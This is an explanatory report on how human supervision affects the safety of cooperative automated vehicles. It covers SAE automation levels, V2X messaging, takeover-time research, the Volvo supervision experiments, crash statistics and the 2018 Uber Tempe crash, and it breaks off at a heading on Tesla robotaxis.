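# Human supervision and the safety of cooperative automated vehicles

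## What are cooperative automated vehicles, and who supervises them?

Cooperative automated vehicles are road vehicles that drive themselves for some or all of a trip and exchange messages with other vehicles and roadside equipment. Their driving automation is software that steers, accelerates and brakes. Their messaging is called vehicle-to-everything communication (V2X), which includes direct messages between vehicles (V2V) and between vehicles and infrastructure such as traffic signals (V2I). People still supervise these vehicles, from the driver's seat or from a remote centre. Whether that supervision prevents harm depends a good deal on what the person has to do.

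Suppose a car is travelling at 80 km/h on a rural road towards a blind bend. Another car has broken down just past the bend and broadcasts a warning, which the approaching car receives 300 metres away. The approaching car would cover that distance in about 13 seconds, and could stop within it by braking very gently, at less than 1 m/s². Without the warning, the driver can't respond until the stopped car comes into view. If that happens at 60 metres, a driver who reacts within one second and brakes hard (7 m/s²) stops after about 57 metres, but one who takes two seconds to react hits the car. Volkswagen already sells cars with a warning system of this kind, called Car2X, and Alina Neacsu's *Car2X vehicle-to-everything technology aims to reduce crashes in Europe* gives a broken-down vehicle after a blind curve as a typical hazard for its use.

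The warning is clearly useful, but who should act on it is less certain. The software could slow the car by itself or leave the braking to the person in the driver's seat, who may not be looking at the road. If that seat is empty, the car could stop and send a remote assistant a request to pull out around the obstacle.

### Who must watch and who must respond

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5. The only parts of that scheme that matter for supervision are who has to watch the road and who has to respond when something goes wrong.

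| SAE level | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road | Who responds to trouble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | The driver, with automatic help in steering or speed at most | The driver | The driver |
| 2 | Automation | The driver, throughout | The driver, with or without a warning |
| 3 | Automation | Automation | Automation, then the driver when it asks |
| 4 | Automation, under set conditions | Automation | Automation |
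| 5 | Automation, wherever a person could drive | Automation | Automation |

Level 2 systems support a human driver. Systems at Levels 3 to 5 are called automated driving systems (ADS) because they perform the whole driving task while engaged. Level 3 and Level 4 systems have an operating domain, which is the set of conditions, such as roads, speeds and weather, in which their makers intend them to work. When a Level 3 system approaches the edge of its domain, it issues a takeover request, which signals that a human must resume driving. A Level 4 system has to work without a human to take over, so if it cannot continue, it performs a minimal risk manoeuvre, usually a controlled stop.

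Between Levels 2 and 3, the duty to watch the driving passes from the human to the system. Phil Koopman points out in *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* that a Level 2 system need not warn anyone of a problem, since the supervisor is supposed to notice it and step in. A car that turns at junctions and stops for red lights is still at Level 2 (informally called "Level 2+") as long as its manufacturer holds a human responsible for safety, even though it might drive just like a robotaxi. A buyer can therefore learn from the level who is responsible for safety, but rather little about how well the car drives.

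As well as watching the road, a Level 2 driver must keep the system within its operating domain if the system does not enforce those limits itself. Koopman doubts that people can do this. He asks how a driver is supposed to know when lane paint has become too faded for the camera to detect if the computer gives no sign. He argues that outside its domain, the automation should refuse to engage or should disengage in an orderly way. This seems right for limits that are a matter of degree, such as fog or worn paint, which the driver cannot measure.

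### Four human roles

People often use "the human in the loop" to describe jobs that have little in common. Four of these jobs matter here, and the example of the car approaching the bend shows how they differ.

With driver support engaged, the human is a driver who watches constantly. The warning appears on the dashboard, and the driver brakes or checks that the car is braking. But if the car slows by itself for an obstacle still hidden by the bend, the driver sees an empty road, thinks the braking is unnecessary, and may press the accelerator. That would be a false intervention, a human action that makes the outcome worse when the automation was behaving correctly. Supervision normally assumes that the supervisor can see at least as much as the machine, but a V2X message can give the car information that the driver cannot check.

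At Level 3, the driver need not watch the road but must be ready to take over when requested. The ADS receives the warning and slows the car. If the stopped vehicle blocks the lane and the ADS cannot pass it within its operating domain, the car issues a takeover request. The driver then has to look up, understand the scene and steer. The takeover time is the interval between the request and the driver's first effective control action. An early message can help by allowing the car to issue the request while there are still seconds to spare.

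A remote assistant works from an operations centre and advises a driverless car without driving it. For example, when the car stops behind another vehicle, it may send a query about whether that vehicle has broken down or is waiting to turn. The assistant answers or suggests a path around it, while the car controls its own steering and braking throughout. A wrong answer can cause damage, and it also counts as a false intervention if the car would have done better alone.

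A remote driver directly steers, accelerates and brakes the vehicle over a data link. Any delay in that link lengthens the stopping distance. At 80 km/h, a quarter-second delay adds between five and six metres, so remote driving is better suited to passing an obstacle slowly than to reacting to one at high speed.

Where a person sits does not determine which job they have. Koopman describes a robotaxi without any driving controls whose remote supervisor watches it continuously, perhaps along with nine other robotaxis. This supervisor does the constant watcher's job from an office, and Koopman warns that a manufacturer could use this arrangement to call the vehicle Level 2 and so avoid the rules for automated vehicles.

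### What the vehicles send one another

V2X messages come in a small number of standard types, which differ somewhat between the United States and Europe.

| Message | Usual sender | What it carries |
|---|---|---|
| Basic Safety Message (US); Cooperative Awareness Message, CAM (Europe) | Every equipped vehicle, up to about ten times a second | Position, speed, heading, size |
| Decentralised Environmental Notification Message (Europe) | A vehicle or roadside unit that detects a hazard | The kind of hazard and where it is |
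| Collective Perception Message, CPM | A vehicle or roadside unit with sensors | Objects the sensors have found, including those without a radio |
| Signal phase and timing, with a map message | A traffic signal | The current phase, the expected change, the lane layout |
| Traveler Information Message (US); In-Vehicle Information (Europe) | The road operator | Signs, speed limits, roadworks |
| Manoeuvre Coordination Message, MCM | An automated vehicle | Planned or requested paths |

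A roadside unit is a radio that the road operator mounts on a signal, a gantry or a works trailer. In Europe, the warning before the bend would be an environmental notification, a type of hazard message. It is useful only while the stopped car is still there.

These messages can give a car earlier warning of more distant hazards. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Cooperative Safety Intelligence in V2X-Enabled Transportation*, survey the research and give three examples of what a car can learn beyond its line of sight: hidden objects, braking several cars ahead, and unsafe manoeuvres in adjacent lanes. They add that the message has to arrive in time, the sender's and receiver's clocks have to agree, and the receiver needs reason to trust the content. A car's own camera has faults too, but it does not depend on equipment outside the car.

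The types are also at different stages of maturity. The *White Paper Connected and Cooperative Automated Driving (CCAD)* (2023), published by the CAR 2 CAR Communication Consortium, an industry association founded by vehicle manufacturers, reviews European projects on cooperative automated driving. It lists manoeuvre coordination messages under two research projects, ADAS&ME and IMAGinE. By 2023, cars in series production were already broadcasting their position and speed.

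### Four classes of cooperation

Vehicles can exchange messages without acting on them together. SAE's document J3216 covers joint action under the name cooperative driving automation, which it divides into four classes, A to D. FAME's *CDA cooperation classes* (2024) ranks these classes by how much cooperation each entails. FAME contributes to an EU-funded taxonomy of connected driving, and its entries follow the 2021 edition of J3216, which SAE revised in April 2025.

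In Class A, status sharing, a participant transmits its position and what it perceives. For example, a lorry on the motorway broadcasts its own speed and the speed of the car in front of it. A car on the slip road, its view blocked by a noise barrier, uses the data to choose a gap. The lorry does not request a response and may receive no confirmation that anyone used its message. FAME's *Status-sharing cooperation* (2025) explains that conventional vehicles and even pedestrians with a suitable device can take part.

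In Class B cooperation, vehicles also share what they intend to do. In the example from FAME's *Intent-sharing cooperation* (2024), a Level 3 car announces that it plans to change lanes, and a nearby Level 4 car slows to keep its distance as the first car merges ahead of it. A turn signal conveys similar information, but only to those who can see it. The receiving car does not have to make room, and the merging car cannot rely on it to do so.

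In Class C, agreement-seeking cooperation, participants negotiate. The car on the slip road proposes that the lorry slow down and let it in ahead, and the lorry accepts, refuses or offers something else. According to FAME's *Agreement-seeking cooperation* (2025), Class C differs from Class B in that a participant may propose a plan for another participant as well as announce its own. Circumstances may still stop a vehicle from following a plan it has accepted, and every participant has to keep driving competently whatever the others do.

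In Class D, or prescriptive, cooperation, one party directs and the other complies. SAE's *Cooperative Driving Automation (CDA) Feature* (2024) describes a merge of this type, in which infrastructure directs the merging vehicles while they exchange status or agreement-seeking messages among themselves. The accompanying test procedure is for proof of concept, in simulation or on a test track, so motorway use is still some way off. Only some parties may give such orders. FAME's *Prescriptive cooperation* (2025) names transport authorities, which may be able to direct any relevant road user, and fleet operations centres, which direct their own vehicles. An operations centre that prescribes an action differs from a remote assistant who suggests a path, because the vehicle has agreed in advance to obey the prescription.

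The human driver's role shrinks along this scale. A person driving an ordinary car can share status and intent. J3216 does not cover human-driven cars or driver support when it discusses negotiated plans, and it rules them out of prescriptive cooperation because the device that receives the order does not control the vehicle. A Level 3 car can negotiate a merge with the lorry while the ADS is driving, but if its driver takes over halfway through, the car may not follow the agreement, because the driver never saw it.

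### Automation and cooperation are separate properties

SAE reserves the term "cooperative automated driving system" for systems that combine automated driving with cooperation. FAME's *Cooperative automated driving system-equipped vehicle* (2025) defines a vehicle with such a system as one that has Level 3, 4 or 5 automation and can also use cooperative driving automation. A vehicle can have either capability without the other.

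Robotaxis such as those of the American company Waymo drive on their own sensors and maps. They stay in contact with their operator, but they do not need broadcasts from other manufacturers' cars to get through a junction. SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Cooperative Driving Automation* (2025), the current edition of J3216, includes an explicit disclaimer that nothing in it should suggest that automation needs cooperation to be safe. By contrast, people drive Volkswagen's cars with Car2X, and the system is meant to inform them. Volkswagen announced in October 2025 that it had sold more than 2 million of these cars to customers in Europe, according to CleanTechnica's *Volkswagen Claims More Than 2 Million Car2X-Equipped Cars In Europe* (2025).

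Automation and cooperation are not fully independent, though. Automation at any level can work without cooperation, but negotiated and prescribed manoeuvres require automation at both ends. For example, connected cars with human drivers can warn one another about a bend but cannot carry out an automatic merge.

### Deployment in late 2026

Europe has the best-documented fleet. C-Roads is a platform through which European states coordinate their V2X services, which the EU calls cooperative intelligent transport systems (C-ITS). Its *9 years of C-ITS operations in Europe* (November 2025) reports about 2.5 million equipped vehicles and about 3,000 roadside units across 21 countries. The CAR 2 CAR Communication Consortium had put the number of vehicles at 1.5 million when it welcomed the EU's revised intelligent transport directive of November 2023. Comparing the C-Roads total with Volkswagen's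 own figure suggests that Volkswagen accounts for roughly four fifths of the fleet, though the number of cars sold may differ slightly from the number equipped. ERTICO, a European transport-technology partnership, cites about 32,700 km of the EU's main road network with C-ITS services. Even if every roadside unit stood on those roads, there would be only one for each 11 km, so a car there is often out of range of a roadside radio and must rely on mobile networks or on other vehicles.

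This growth came without a binding EU specification. The European Commission adopted one in March 2019, but Parliament and the Council objected and it never entered into force, according to the Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026). Work on a new specification is at an early stage. A first workshop took place in June 2025, and a supporting study is due to start in 2026. Meanwhile, C-Roads and the consortium published a harmonised profile for short-range radio in September 2025.

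In January 2017, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration proposed requiring V2V radios in new light vehicles, but it withdrew the proposal in November 2023. Federal policy now works through grants. In autumn 2024, the US Department of Transportation (USDOT) awarded $60 million to sites in Arizona, Texas and Utah, according to USDOT's *Saving Lives with Connectivity*. The sites have up to 18 months to design, build and test. They must then operate for at least a year and afterwards keep the equipment running for five years without further money from the programme. USDOT's timetable put the start of the operating year around spring 2026.

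USDOT staff visited the Texas site in May 2026 for a readiness check. The department's Joint Program Office for intelligent transport, ITS JPO (2026), reported that the site's team presented 15 uses of V2X, with roadside units at real intersections in Houston and onboard units in several test vehicles. In Michigan, the state transport department has an operational V2X environment along the M-1 corridor and Interstate 94. These are working systems, but an ordinary American driver is unlikely to meet another equipped car. The long-term targets in USDOT's national plan include five V2X uses operating in all 50 states.

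China has relied more on central direction. In July 2024 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and four other ministries named 20 pilot cities for "vehicle-road-cloud integration", a 2024 to 2026 programme that connects vehicles with roadside sensors and shared cloud platforms. Infrastructure does more of the sensing than in Car2X, where the stopped car can send the warning before the bend directly.

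## Can a person who is watching rather than driving take over in time?

Most people can take over from an automated car within a few seconds of a clear signal. Safety depends more on the slowest drivers and on failures without a signal. At the blind bend, the car receives the warning about 13 seconds before it would reach the stopped vehicle. If the car then issues a takeover request, a driver who has been reading has a lot to do in that time.

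### From the request to steady control

The driver first has to notice the request to take over. A driver looking at a phone can easily miss a message that only lights up on the dashboard. Sometimes the automation fails without detecting its own fault, so it sends no message, which researchers call a silent failure.

Next, the driver looks up and reaches for the controls. *A method to assess the safety implications of authority transitions* (Papadimitriou, Athanasiadis and colleagues, 2024) cites baseline times at Level 3 of about 0.7 to 1 second for the first look at the road and 1.2 to 1.8 seconds for the first contact with the steering wheel. These times are short, but the driver may look at the dashboard instead of the road, and a driver holding a phone has to put it down first.

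Understanding the situation takes longer. *Regaining situational awareness as a user in charge*, research published by the UK government, describes three levels of awareness that a driver has to rebuild: perceiving the surroundings, comprehending the situation, and projecting what will happen next. A driver approaching the blind bend can perceive everything in view and still not comprehend the situation, because the stopped car is out of sight.

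The driver then has to decide whether to brake, steer or let the car respond, and then act. Even after a correct decision, the driver can fail at the last step, bringing the car back to a steady speed and path. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, review 100 articles and warn that drivers who have very little time tend to overreact. On a rural road, a hard swerve around the stopped car could put the driver in the path of an oncoming car.

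These steps overlap. Drivers often put their hands on the wheel before they know what to do with it, which makes it hard to say when a takeover is complete.

### How long takeovers take

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 520 mean or median takeover times from 129 studies. These averaged 2.72 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds, so at least seven in ten of them were below five seconds, whatever the shape of the distribution. At 80 km/h, a car covers 60 metres in 2.72 seconds.

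Average takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, but they depend on how soon drivers choose to act as well as how quickly they can. The drivers in the experiment with the longest times had a 60-second countdown and presumably saw no reason to hurry, so the result doesn't show that people need 20 seconds. An earlier review of 25 studies, which Zhang and colleagues summarise, also found that drivers took longer when they had more time. They took 1.14 seconds on average when they had three seconds before the automation reached its limit, and 3.04 seconds when they had seven.

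According to the summary of the meta-analysis by Papadimitriou and colleagues, using a handheld device added 1.33 seconds to takeover time on average, while a request by sound or vibration saved 1.41 seconds. Drivers who had already been through one takeover in the experiment were a second faster the next time. This last effect is a reason for caution in applying the results to real roads, where a driver's first takeover may come after months without one.

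Almost all of these studies used driving simulators. Liang and colleagues calculate an average of only 1.14 seconds for 1,143 takeovers in real cars from four manufacturers. The people in those cars were probably test drivers already watching the road, so the figure is weak evidence of how quickly an ordinary owner watching a film would take over.

A mean takeover time also doesn't show the slowest drivers, who matter most for safety. Martens and Zhang (2020) note in *Transition from automated to manual driving* that individual drivers in their meta-analysis could have taken much longer than the averages, and that collisions come from the outliers. Takeover times are right-skewed, meaning that most are short and a few are very long.

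In one experiment that Liang and colleagues tabulate, young drivers who were reading when the takeover request came took 3.61 seconds on average to begin responding, with a standard deviation of 1.79 seconds. If their times followed a log-normal curve, a common shape for skewed data, about 18% would need more than five seconds and 1% would need more than nine and a half. A manufacturer that allowed five seconds because the average was under four would then leave nearly a fifth of these drivers without enough time even to begin.

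### Why a first touch is not yet control

The takeover times in these studies end when the driver first acts on the controls, so they leave out the time the car then takes to stop. Zhang and colleagues counted a takeover as complete when the driver first braked, steered or pressed a button. Liang and colleagues use a stricter definition, the first conscious input, which researchers usually take to be a turn of the steering wheel by more than 2 degrees or a press of the brake pedal beyond 10% of its travel. They prefer it because the time drivers need to get their hands and feet into position hardly varies between situations, and the movement may be close to a reflex.

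Suppose a car travelling at 80 km/h issues a takeover request five seconds before it would hit an obstacle, and holds its speed until the driver acts. The car is 111 metres from the obstacle when it issues the request. Hard braking at 7 m/s² takes 35 metres, so the driver has to start braking within about 3.4 seconds. A driver who starts braking after four seconds has responded within the five seconds but still hits the obstacle, unless there is room to steer around it.

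Papadimitriou and colleagues propose a measure that would catch this case. Their "time to control" runs until the driver no longer needs to brake to avoid a collision, and they compare it with the last moment when a collision can still be avoided. In their traffic simulations, this comparison identified conflicts and virtual crashes that were missed by the usual test of whether takeover time is shorter than the time available. They also note that vehicles with cooperative adaptive cruise control (CACC), which follow one another automatically using the lead vehicle's transmitted acceleration, can keep gaps of 0.6 to 0.9 seconds. If the lead vehicle stopped abruptly, a following driver could not take over in time.

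### Why reliable automation is hard to watch

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the "ironies of automation". Designers automate a task because they think people do it unreliably, but they leave people to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Taking over is harder than the routine work was, and the operator now gets less practice at both.

*Human factors of transitions in automated driving* (Lu, Happee and colleagues, 2016) applies this argument to cars. It cites research going back to 1950 on how poorly people perform at supervisory tasks, and a meta-analysis of 18 experiments on automation in general, which found that performance after a failure gets worse as the degree of automation rises. It also reports an argument that intermediate levels of automation may be the most hazardous, because they require a person to stay vigilant for long periods with little to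 do.

Merat and Louw (2020), in *Allocation of Function to Humans and Automation and the Transfer of Control*, describe how supervision decays. People first pay less attention to a task that the machine is doing well, and so lose track of the situation around them. They become drowsy, and over a longer period their driving skill declines. Assigning a driver the duty to watch, in a handbook or a contract, does not change any of this. Lu and colleagues therefore classify driving by what the person is doing. Two drivers in identical cars may be in different states if one watches the road all the time and the other only glances at it.

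Merat and Louw describe a simulator experiment in which divided attention made drivers worse at taking over. In one drive, participants read words on road signs while the automation drove, which kept their eyes on the road. In the other, they also did a visual search task on a screen near the gear lever. The automation then failed silently. With the additional task, drivers took longer to take over, left their lane more often, and had a more erratic gaze.

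Even attentive supervisors are slower to act than drivers. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, another simulator study, found that people using hands-off driver support began their first relevant manoeuvre later than people driving manually, and with less time left before a collision. Most of the manual drivers acted before a hazard became pressing. Supervisors are probably slower because they must also work out whether the car will respond by itself. The surest way to find out is to wait, which leaves them less time to act if it doesn't.

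### Drivers who watched the road and still crashed

*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports experiments at Volvo Cars that tested this with 106 employees whose jobs did not involve developing automation. For 30 minutes, each sat at the wheel of a car that steered and kept its distance almost perfectly as it followed a robot-controlled lead car around a rural test track at up to 70 km/h. The lead car then swerved around an obstacle, either an inflatable car or a full garbage bag, about three seconds before the participant's car would reach it. The obstacle had been briefly visible on a curve 14 seconds before that point, until the lead car hid it again.

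All the drivers were told to supervise the automation and knew they could override it by steering or braking. The three experiments differed in how much else the drivers knew and which reminders they received.

| Experiment | Drivers | Preparation | Reminders | At the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | Brief instructions | None | The car braked by itself; one driver steered before it did |
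| 2 | 16 | Two-page manual on the car's limits and the driver's duty | Eyes on the road | 5 crashed |
| 3, first group | 30 | 30-minute course on the car's limits | Eyes on the road | 7 crashed |
| 3, second group | 30 | The same course | Eyes on the road and hands on the wheel | 9 crashed |

In the second and third experiments the car did not brake for the obstacle, and 21 of the 76 drivers (28%) hit it. The course in the third experiment had stated plainly that the car does not detect objects on the road and included a video showing how to respond to them. Most participants had attended it between one day and two weeks earlier.

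Victor and colleagues conclude that these drivers crashed with their eyes on the threat. In the second experiment, all five drivers who hit the bag did look ahead throughout the last five seconds. In the third, 38% of those who crashed glanced away during those five seconds, compared with 7% of those who avoided the obstacle. Inattention therefore explains some of the crashes, but most of the drivers who crashed were looking straight ahead as the obstacle came back into view.

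In interviews, most of the drivers who crashed in the third experiment said they had realised too late that they needed to act, and many across both experiments said they had trusted the car. One driver who hit the bag had been about to steer but "thought the car would steer away from the bag". On a seven-point scale, those who crashed rated their trust in the car at 6.2 on average, and those who did not at 3.8. The drivers gave these ratings after the event, so they may partly be explaining their own behaviour, though one would expect a crash to lower trust.

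Half an hour of faultless driving is weak evidence that a car can handle an emergency. At 70 km/h, the car covers 35 kilometres in that time, and a system that failed once every 100 kilometres on average would drive that far without a failure about 70% of the time. Yet for more than a quarter of the drivers, the faultless driving outweighed an explicit warning. Seeing an earlier failure did not solve the problem either. In the second experiment, the car drifted into the next lane halfway through the drive. Six of the 16 drivers did nothing about it, and five drivers failed to avoid the garbage bag 15 minutes later.

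The 28% rate probably does not carry over to public roads. The track had no other traffic, a safety driver was on board, and some participants said that hitting the target would probably not have been dangerous. The sample was also small, so the true rate under the same conditions could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 39%. But the experiments do show that some drivers fail to act even when they are looking at a hazard and have been told that the car won't avoid it.

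### What warnings and displays change

The Volvo drivers received no warning about the obstacle, but a Level 3 car is supposed to give one. UC Davis' *Human-Autonomy Teaming and Takeover Performance in Automated Driving Systems* summarises a recent simulator study at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), in which 72 participants supervised a Level 3 car. The probability of a collision was 6% with a timely warning and up to 52% without one. Heavy traffic increased the drivers' workload and often outweighed the benefit of the warning. These figures come from a draft under review, so they may change.

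Correa-Jullian, Han and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Trust in Automation on Safety Outcomes*, describe the set-up and report on trust. Each participant drove four short scenarios. At a random moment, the automation began to follow the car in front too closely. When that car slowed down, the participant either saw an on-screen message to brake or received no message. After the researchers discarded sessions with technical faults, 50 participants aged 19 to 39 remained.

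The share of participants who agreed that they would feel safe in an automated vehicle fell from 74% before the test to 28% afterwards. Participants trusted the system more after scenarios with a warning (4.7 out of 7) than after those without (3.9). Experiencing failures can apparently correct excessive trust, at least during a laboratory session. Correa-Jullian and colleagues leave the analysis of reaction times and crashes to later work, so it is still unknown whether the more sceptical participants took over sooner.

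The automation can give a warning only if it detects that something is wrong. The UCLA researchers could trigger theirs whenever the gap became too small, but a car that has not detected a garbage bag cannot warn anyone about it. The difference between 6% and 52% therefore measures how much safety depends on the car detecting its own failures.

Another approach is to show drivers continuously what the car perceives. *With a Little Help From My Car* (*Human Factors*, February 2026) studied this in complex urban environments. Drivers who could see what the car perceived switched the automation off less often and responded to takeovers no later than other drivers.

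If drivers switch the automation off less often, that is an improvement only when the car was handling the situation. It would be doing so as it approached the blind bend, and showing the stopped car on the display would give the driver less reason to override the braking. But if the sensors miss an object, the display will omit it too. A driver could notice the omission by comparing the display with the road, but that is harder than just watching the road.

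### What driver monitoring can detect

Driver monitoring systems check whether drivers are looking at the road or holding the wheel, and remind them if not. In the Volvo experiments, reminders reduced long glances away from the road. In the first experiment, without reminders, 11 of the 30 drivers looked away for more than eight seconds at a stretch, and one stared at the centre of the steering wheel for almost 40 seconds. In the second, the car showed a message after a single glance of more than 3.4 seconds, and after seven seconds it showed a red icon and slowed gently. Nobody in that experiment looked away for more than eight seconds. For the typical driver, the share of glances away from the road that lasted over two seconds fell from 11.3% in the first experiment to 7.0% in the second.

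The improvement also held between 15 and 10 seconds before drivers reached the obstacle, when those without reminders looked ahead 76% of the time and those with reminders 93%. Some of this difference may be due to the instructions, which were also fuller in the second experiment. In that experiment, a person in the back seat watched the driver's face on video and triggered the reminders. The result therefore shows what reminders can do if detection works as well as a human observer, whereas a production camera has to cope with sunglasses and low sun.

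The hands-on-wheel reminders also worked, in that people held the wheel, but they did not reduce crashes. Nine of the 30 drivers who received them hit the obstacle (30%), compared with seven of the 30 who received only the reminders to look (23%). That difference could easily be due to chance, and the groups were too small to rule out a moderate benefit. Still, seven of the nine drivers who crashed after receiving hands-on-wheel reminders had their hands on the wheel in the last 15 seconds.

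A camera can detect that someone is looking at a garbage bag, but not whether they expect the car to steer around it. Torque on the steering wheel is even more ambiguous. In interviews reported in *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, one user of Tesla's Autopilot found it hard to show that their hands were on the wheel without accidentally switching the system off, so the check itself caused an unwanted takeover. Another forgot to nudge the wheel while on the phone or listening to music, and the system locked the driver out of Autopilot, returning control to someone it had just identified as inattentive.

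Monitoring is still useful. It removes the longest glances away from the road, and since the drivers who crashed in the third Volvo experiment had looked away more often than the others, stricter limits might have kept a few of them from crashing. It works best for drivers who are not looking at the road, and has to be combined with other measures for those who are looking but waiting for the car to act.

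### When a takeover is likely to work

Longer notice helps because drivers use only part of the extra time to take over. Papadimitriou and colleagues cite a finding that each extra second of notice lengthens the takeover by only 0.27 seconds, which leaves nearly three quarters of a second to understand the scene and control the car. Earlier reviews judged seven seconds to be the minimum for a fully distracted driver and ten seconds to be adequate.

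Liang and colleagues warn that a driver may mistake a very early request to take over for a false alarm and ignore it. They propose that the car predict how long its current driver will need and add a buffer, but nobody has yet established how accurate such predictions could be. For planned handovers, the request can build up gradually. *When there is no rush to take over* describes a simulator experiment in which 32 participants approached a motorway exit and some received information first, then a warning, and finally a command.

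An early request also needs a reason the driver can understand, particularly if the cause is out of sight. A driver given the message "stopped car after the bend" knows what to look for and what to do, while one given only "take over now" has to work out both while the car is moving. To use either message, the driver has to be awake and reasonably attentive, and should not be holding a phone.

If the car stays stable until the driver takes over, it can make up for some of what the driver lacks. Suppose it is travelling at 80 km/h and starts slowing at a gentle 1.5 m/s² as soon as it receives the warning, 300 metres before the stopped vehicle. After seven seconds it is down to about 42 km/h with some 180 metres to go, so the driver has another 15 seconds even if the car stops slowing at that point. If it had stayed at 80 km/h, the driver would have only six and a half seconds left.

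A car that can keep slowing until it stops does not need the driver to respond. In the first of the Volvo experiments, one participant was asleep when the car reached the obstacle, and the automatic braking stopped it just short of a collision. The staff on board then asked the driver to brake, but the driver pressed the accelerator by mistake.

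## What do crash records show about driving with and without a human supervisor?

Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than human drivers in the same cities. Cars with driver support seem to crash about as often as similar cars that have only automatic braking. Neither result shows how much difference a supervisor makes, because that would require comparing the same software on the same roads with and without a person watching. The public records contain no such comparison. They cover three separate arrangements: owners watching driver support, trained employees watching an automated driving system, and cars with nobody in the driver's seat.

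### Owners watching driver support

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American motor insurers fund, and its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), compared BMW and Nissan cars that had driver support with similar cars that didn't. HLDI analysed insurance claims in 2021, and IIHS later added police reports. IIHS (2024) found little evidence that "partial automation", its name for driver support, prevents crashes. Its president compared the technology to conveniences such as power windows and heated seats.

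The benefits came mainly from features simpler than driver support. According to Edmunds' *IIHS finds automation does little to make your car safer*, BMW and Mini cars with automatic emergency braking had 13% fewer claims for damage to other people's property. The reduction was 25% for cars that also had adaptive cruise control, and nearly the same for cars that had lane centring as well, which makes the package driver support. CleanTechnica (2024) reports 8% fewer such claims for Nissan Rogues with collision warning and automatic braking, and no further benefit from adaptive cruise control or from ProPILOT Assist, Nissan's driver support.

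HLDI could not separate motorway crashes from crashes on residential streets, where drivers probably had the system off. According to Automotive Dive, IIHS used police reports to pick out rear-end and lane-departure crashes, which driver support should help prevent. BMWs with driver support still did no better than BMWs with lane departure prevention alone. Nissans with ProPILOT did have lower crash rates on motorways, but people who pay for such a system may also drive differently.

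These studies compare cars that have the feature with cars that don't, whether or not it was on. Suppose owners use driver support for 10% of their miles and it halves their risk of crashing there. Their total crashes would fall by only 5%, which would be hard to distinguish from the effect of differences between buyers. A moderate increase in risk would be just as hard to detect. The cars were also five to eleven years old, and HLDI allows that newer systems may do better, according to *IIHS study says partial automation may not prevent crashes*.

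### NHTSA's investigations of Tesla

Federal investigators look for defects, so their files show how supervision fails, but not how often it fails. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has two large investigations of the driver-support system Tesla sells as Full Self-Driving (FSD).

NHTSA opened the first investigation, which covers 2.9 million vehicles, in October 2025 after reports of Teslas running red lights or driving on the wrong side of the road. Ott reports in *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech* that complaints had reached 62 by December, and that NHTSA gave Tesla until 23 February 2026 to answer its questions. Tesla says it has repeatedly told drivers to be ready to intervene at all times. Many of the drivers in these crashes said the car behaved erratically without warning.

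The second investigation concerns glare, dust and other conditions that obscure the cameras' view. In March 2026, NHTSA moved it to an engineering analysis, usually the last stage before a recall, according to Infostart's *Bajban a Tesla önvezető álmai* (2026), a Hungarian report that draws on Reuters. The investigation covers about 3.2 million vehicles. NHTSA had linked nine crashes to the problem, one of them fatal, and was examining six more. In several, the car lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. NHTSA is also examining whether the system warns drivers in time when the cameras' view deteriorates.

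*Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) describes a New Jersey crash in which a Tesla crossed the central reservation and killed a man. Tesla confirmed to NHTSA that driver support was on but redacted the details. A month later, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) identified three more fatal crashes. Without the details, nobody outside the company and the agency can tell whether the driver was inattentive, had too little time, or pressed the wrong pedal.

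The totals are also rising. In *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, Motorhead (2026), a pseudonymous critic of Tesla, counts 950 crashes in which an airbag deployed in Teslas using driver assistance from January to September 2026, about 2.7 times as many as a year earlier. Motorhead argues that crashes have risen faster than miles driven. Over roughly the same period, however, the share of FSD miles driven off the highway rose from 36% to 42%, and city streets offer more chances to crash. Part of any increase in the crash rate could therefore come from this shift.

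### The test driver in Tempe

Uber was already training, paying and filming its supervisors when one of its test cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents independently of the regulators, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

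The car, a modified Volvo XC90, had been driving itself for about 19 minutes. It was dark, but the road was dry and had street lighting. The car was travelling at 72 km/h toward a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road where there was no crosswalk. The automated driving system detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact and tracked her until it hit her, but it never classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path correctly.

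When the system determined that a collision was imminent, its design prevented emergency braking and left the response to the operator. She had been looking down towards her phone at the bottom of the centre console. She looked up about one second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The car hit the pedestrian at 63 km/h.

A car braking at 7 m/s² from 72 km/h needs about 29 metres to stop, a distance it would cover in 1.4 seconds at 72 km/h. By the time the operator looked up, braking instantly would have reduced the impact speed but could not have stopped the car before it reached the pedestrian. The NTSB judged that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

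The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and failure to deal with complacency as contributing factors, along with the pedestrian's crossing and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. Uber had also deactivated Volvo's collision warning and automatic emergency braking without fully replacing them. With those systems off and its own software unable to brake hard, Uber depended on the operator's attention when the software failed. After the crash, Uber made the Volvo systems available again while its automation was driving.

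The same car would have hit the pedestrian without the operator, but her presence was part of the reason Uber could leave out emergency braking. A supervisor can indirectly make a system less safe if designers use the person as a reason to remove other protection.

### Tesla's monitored robotaxis

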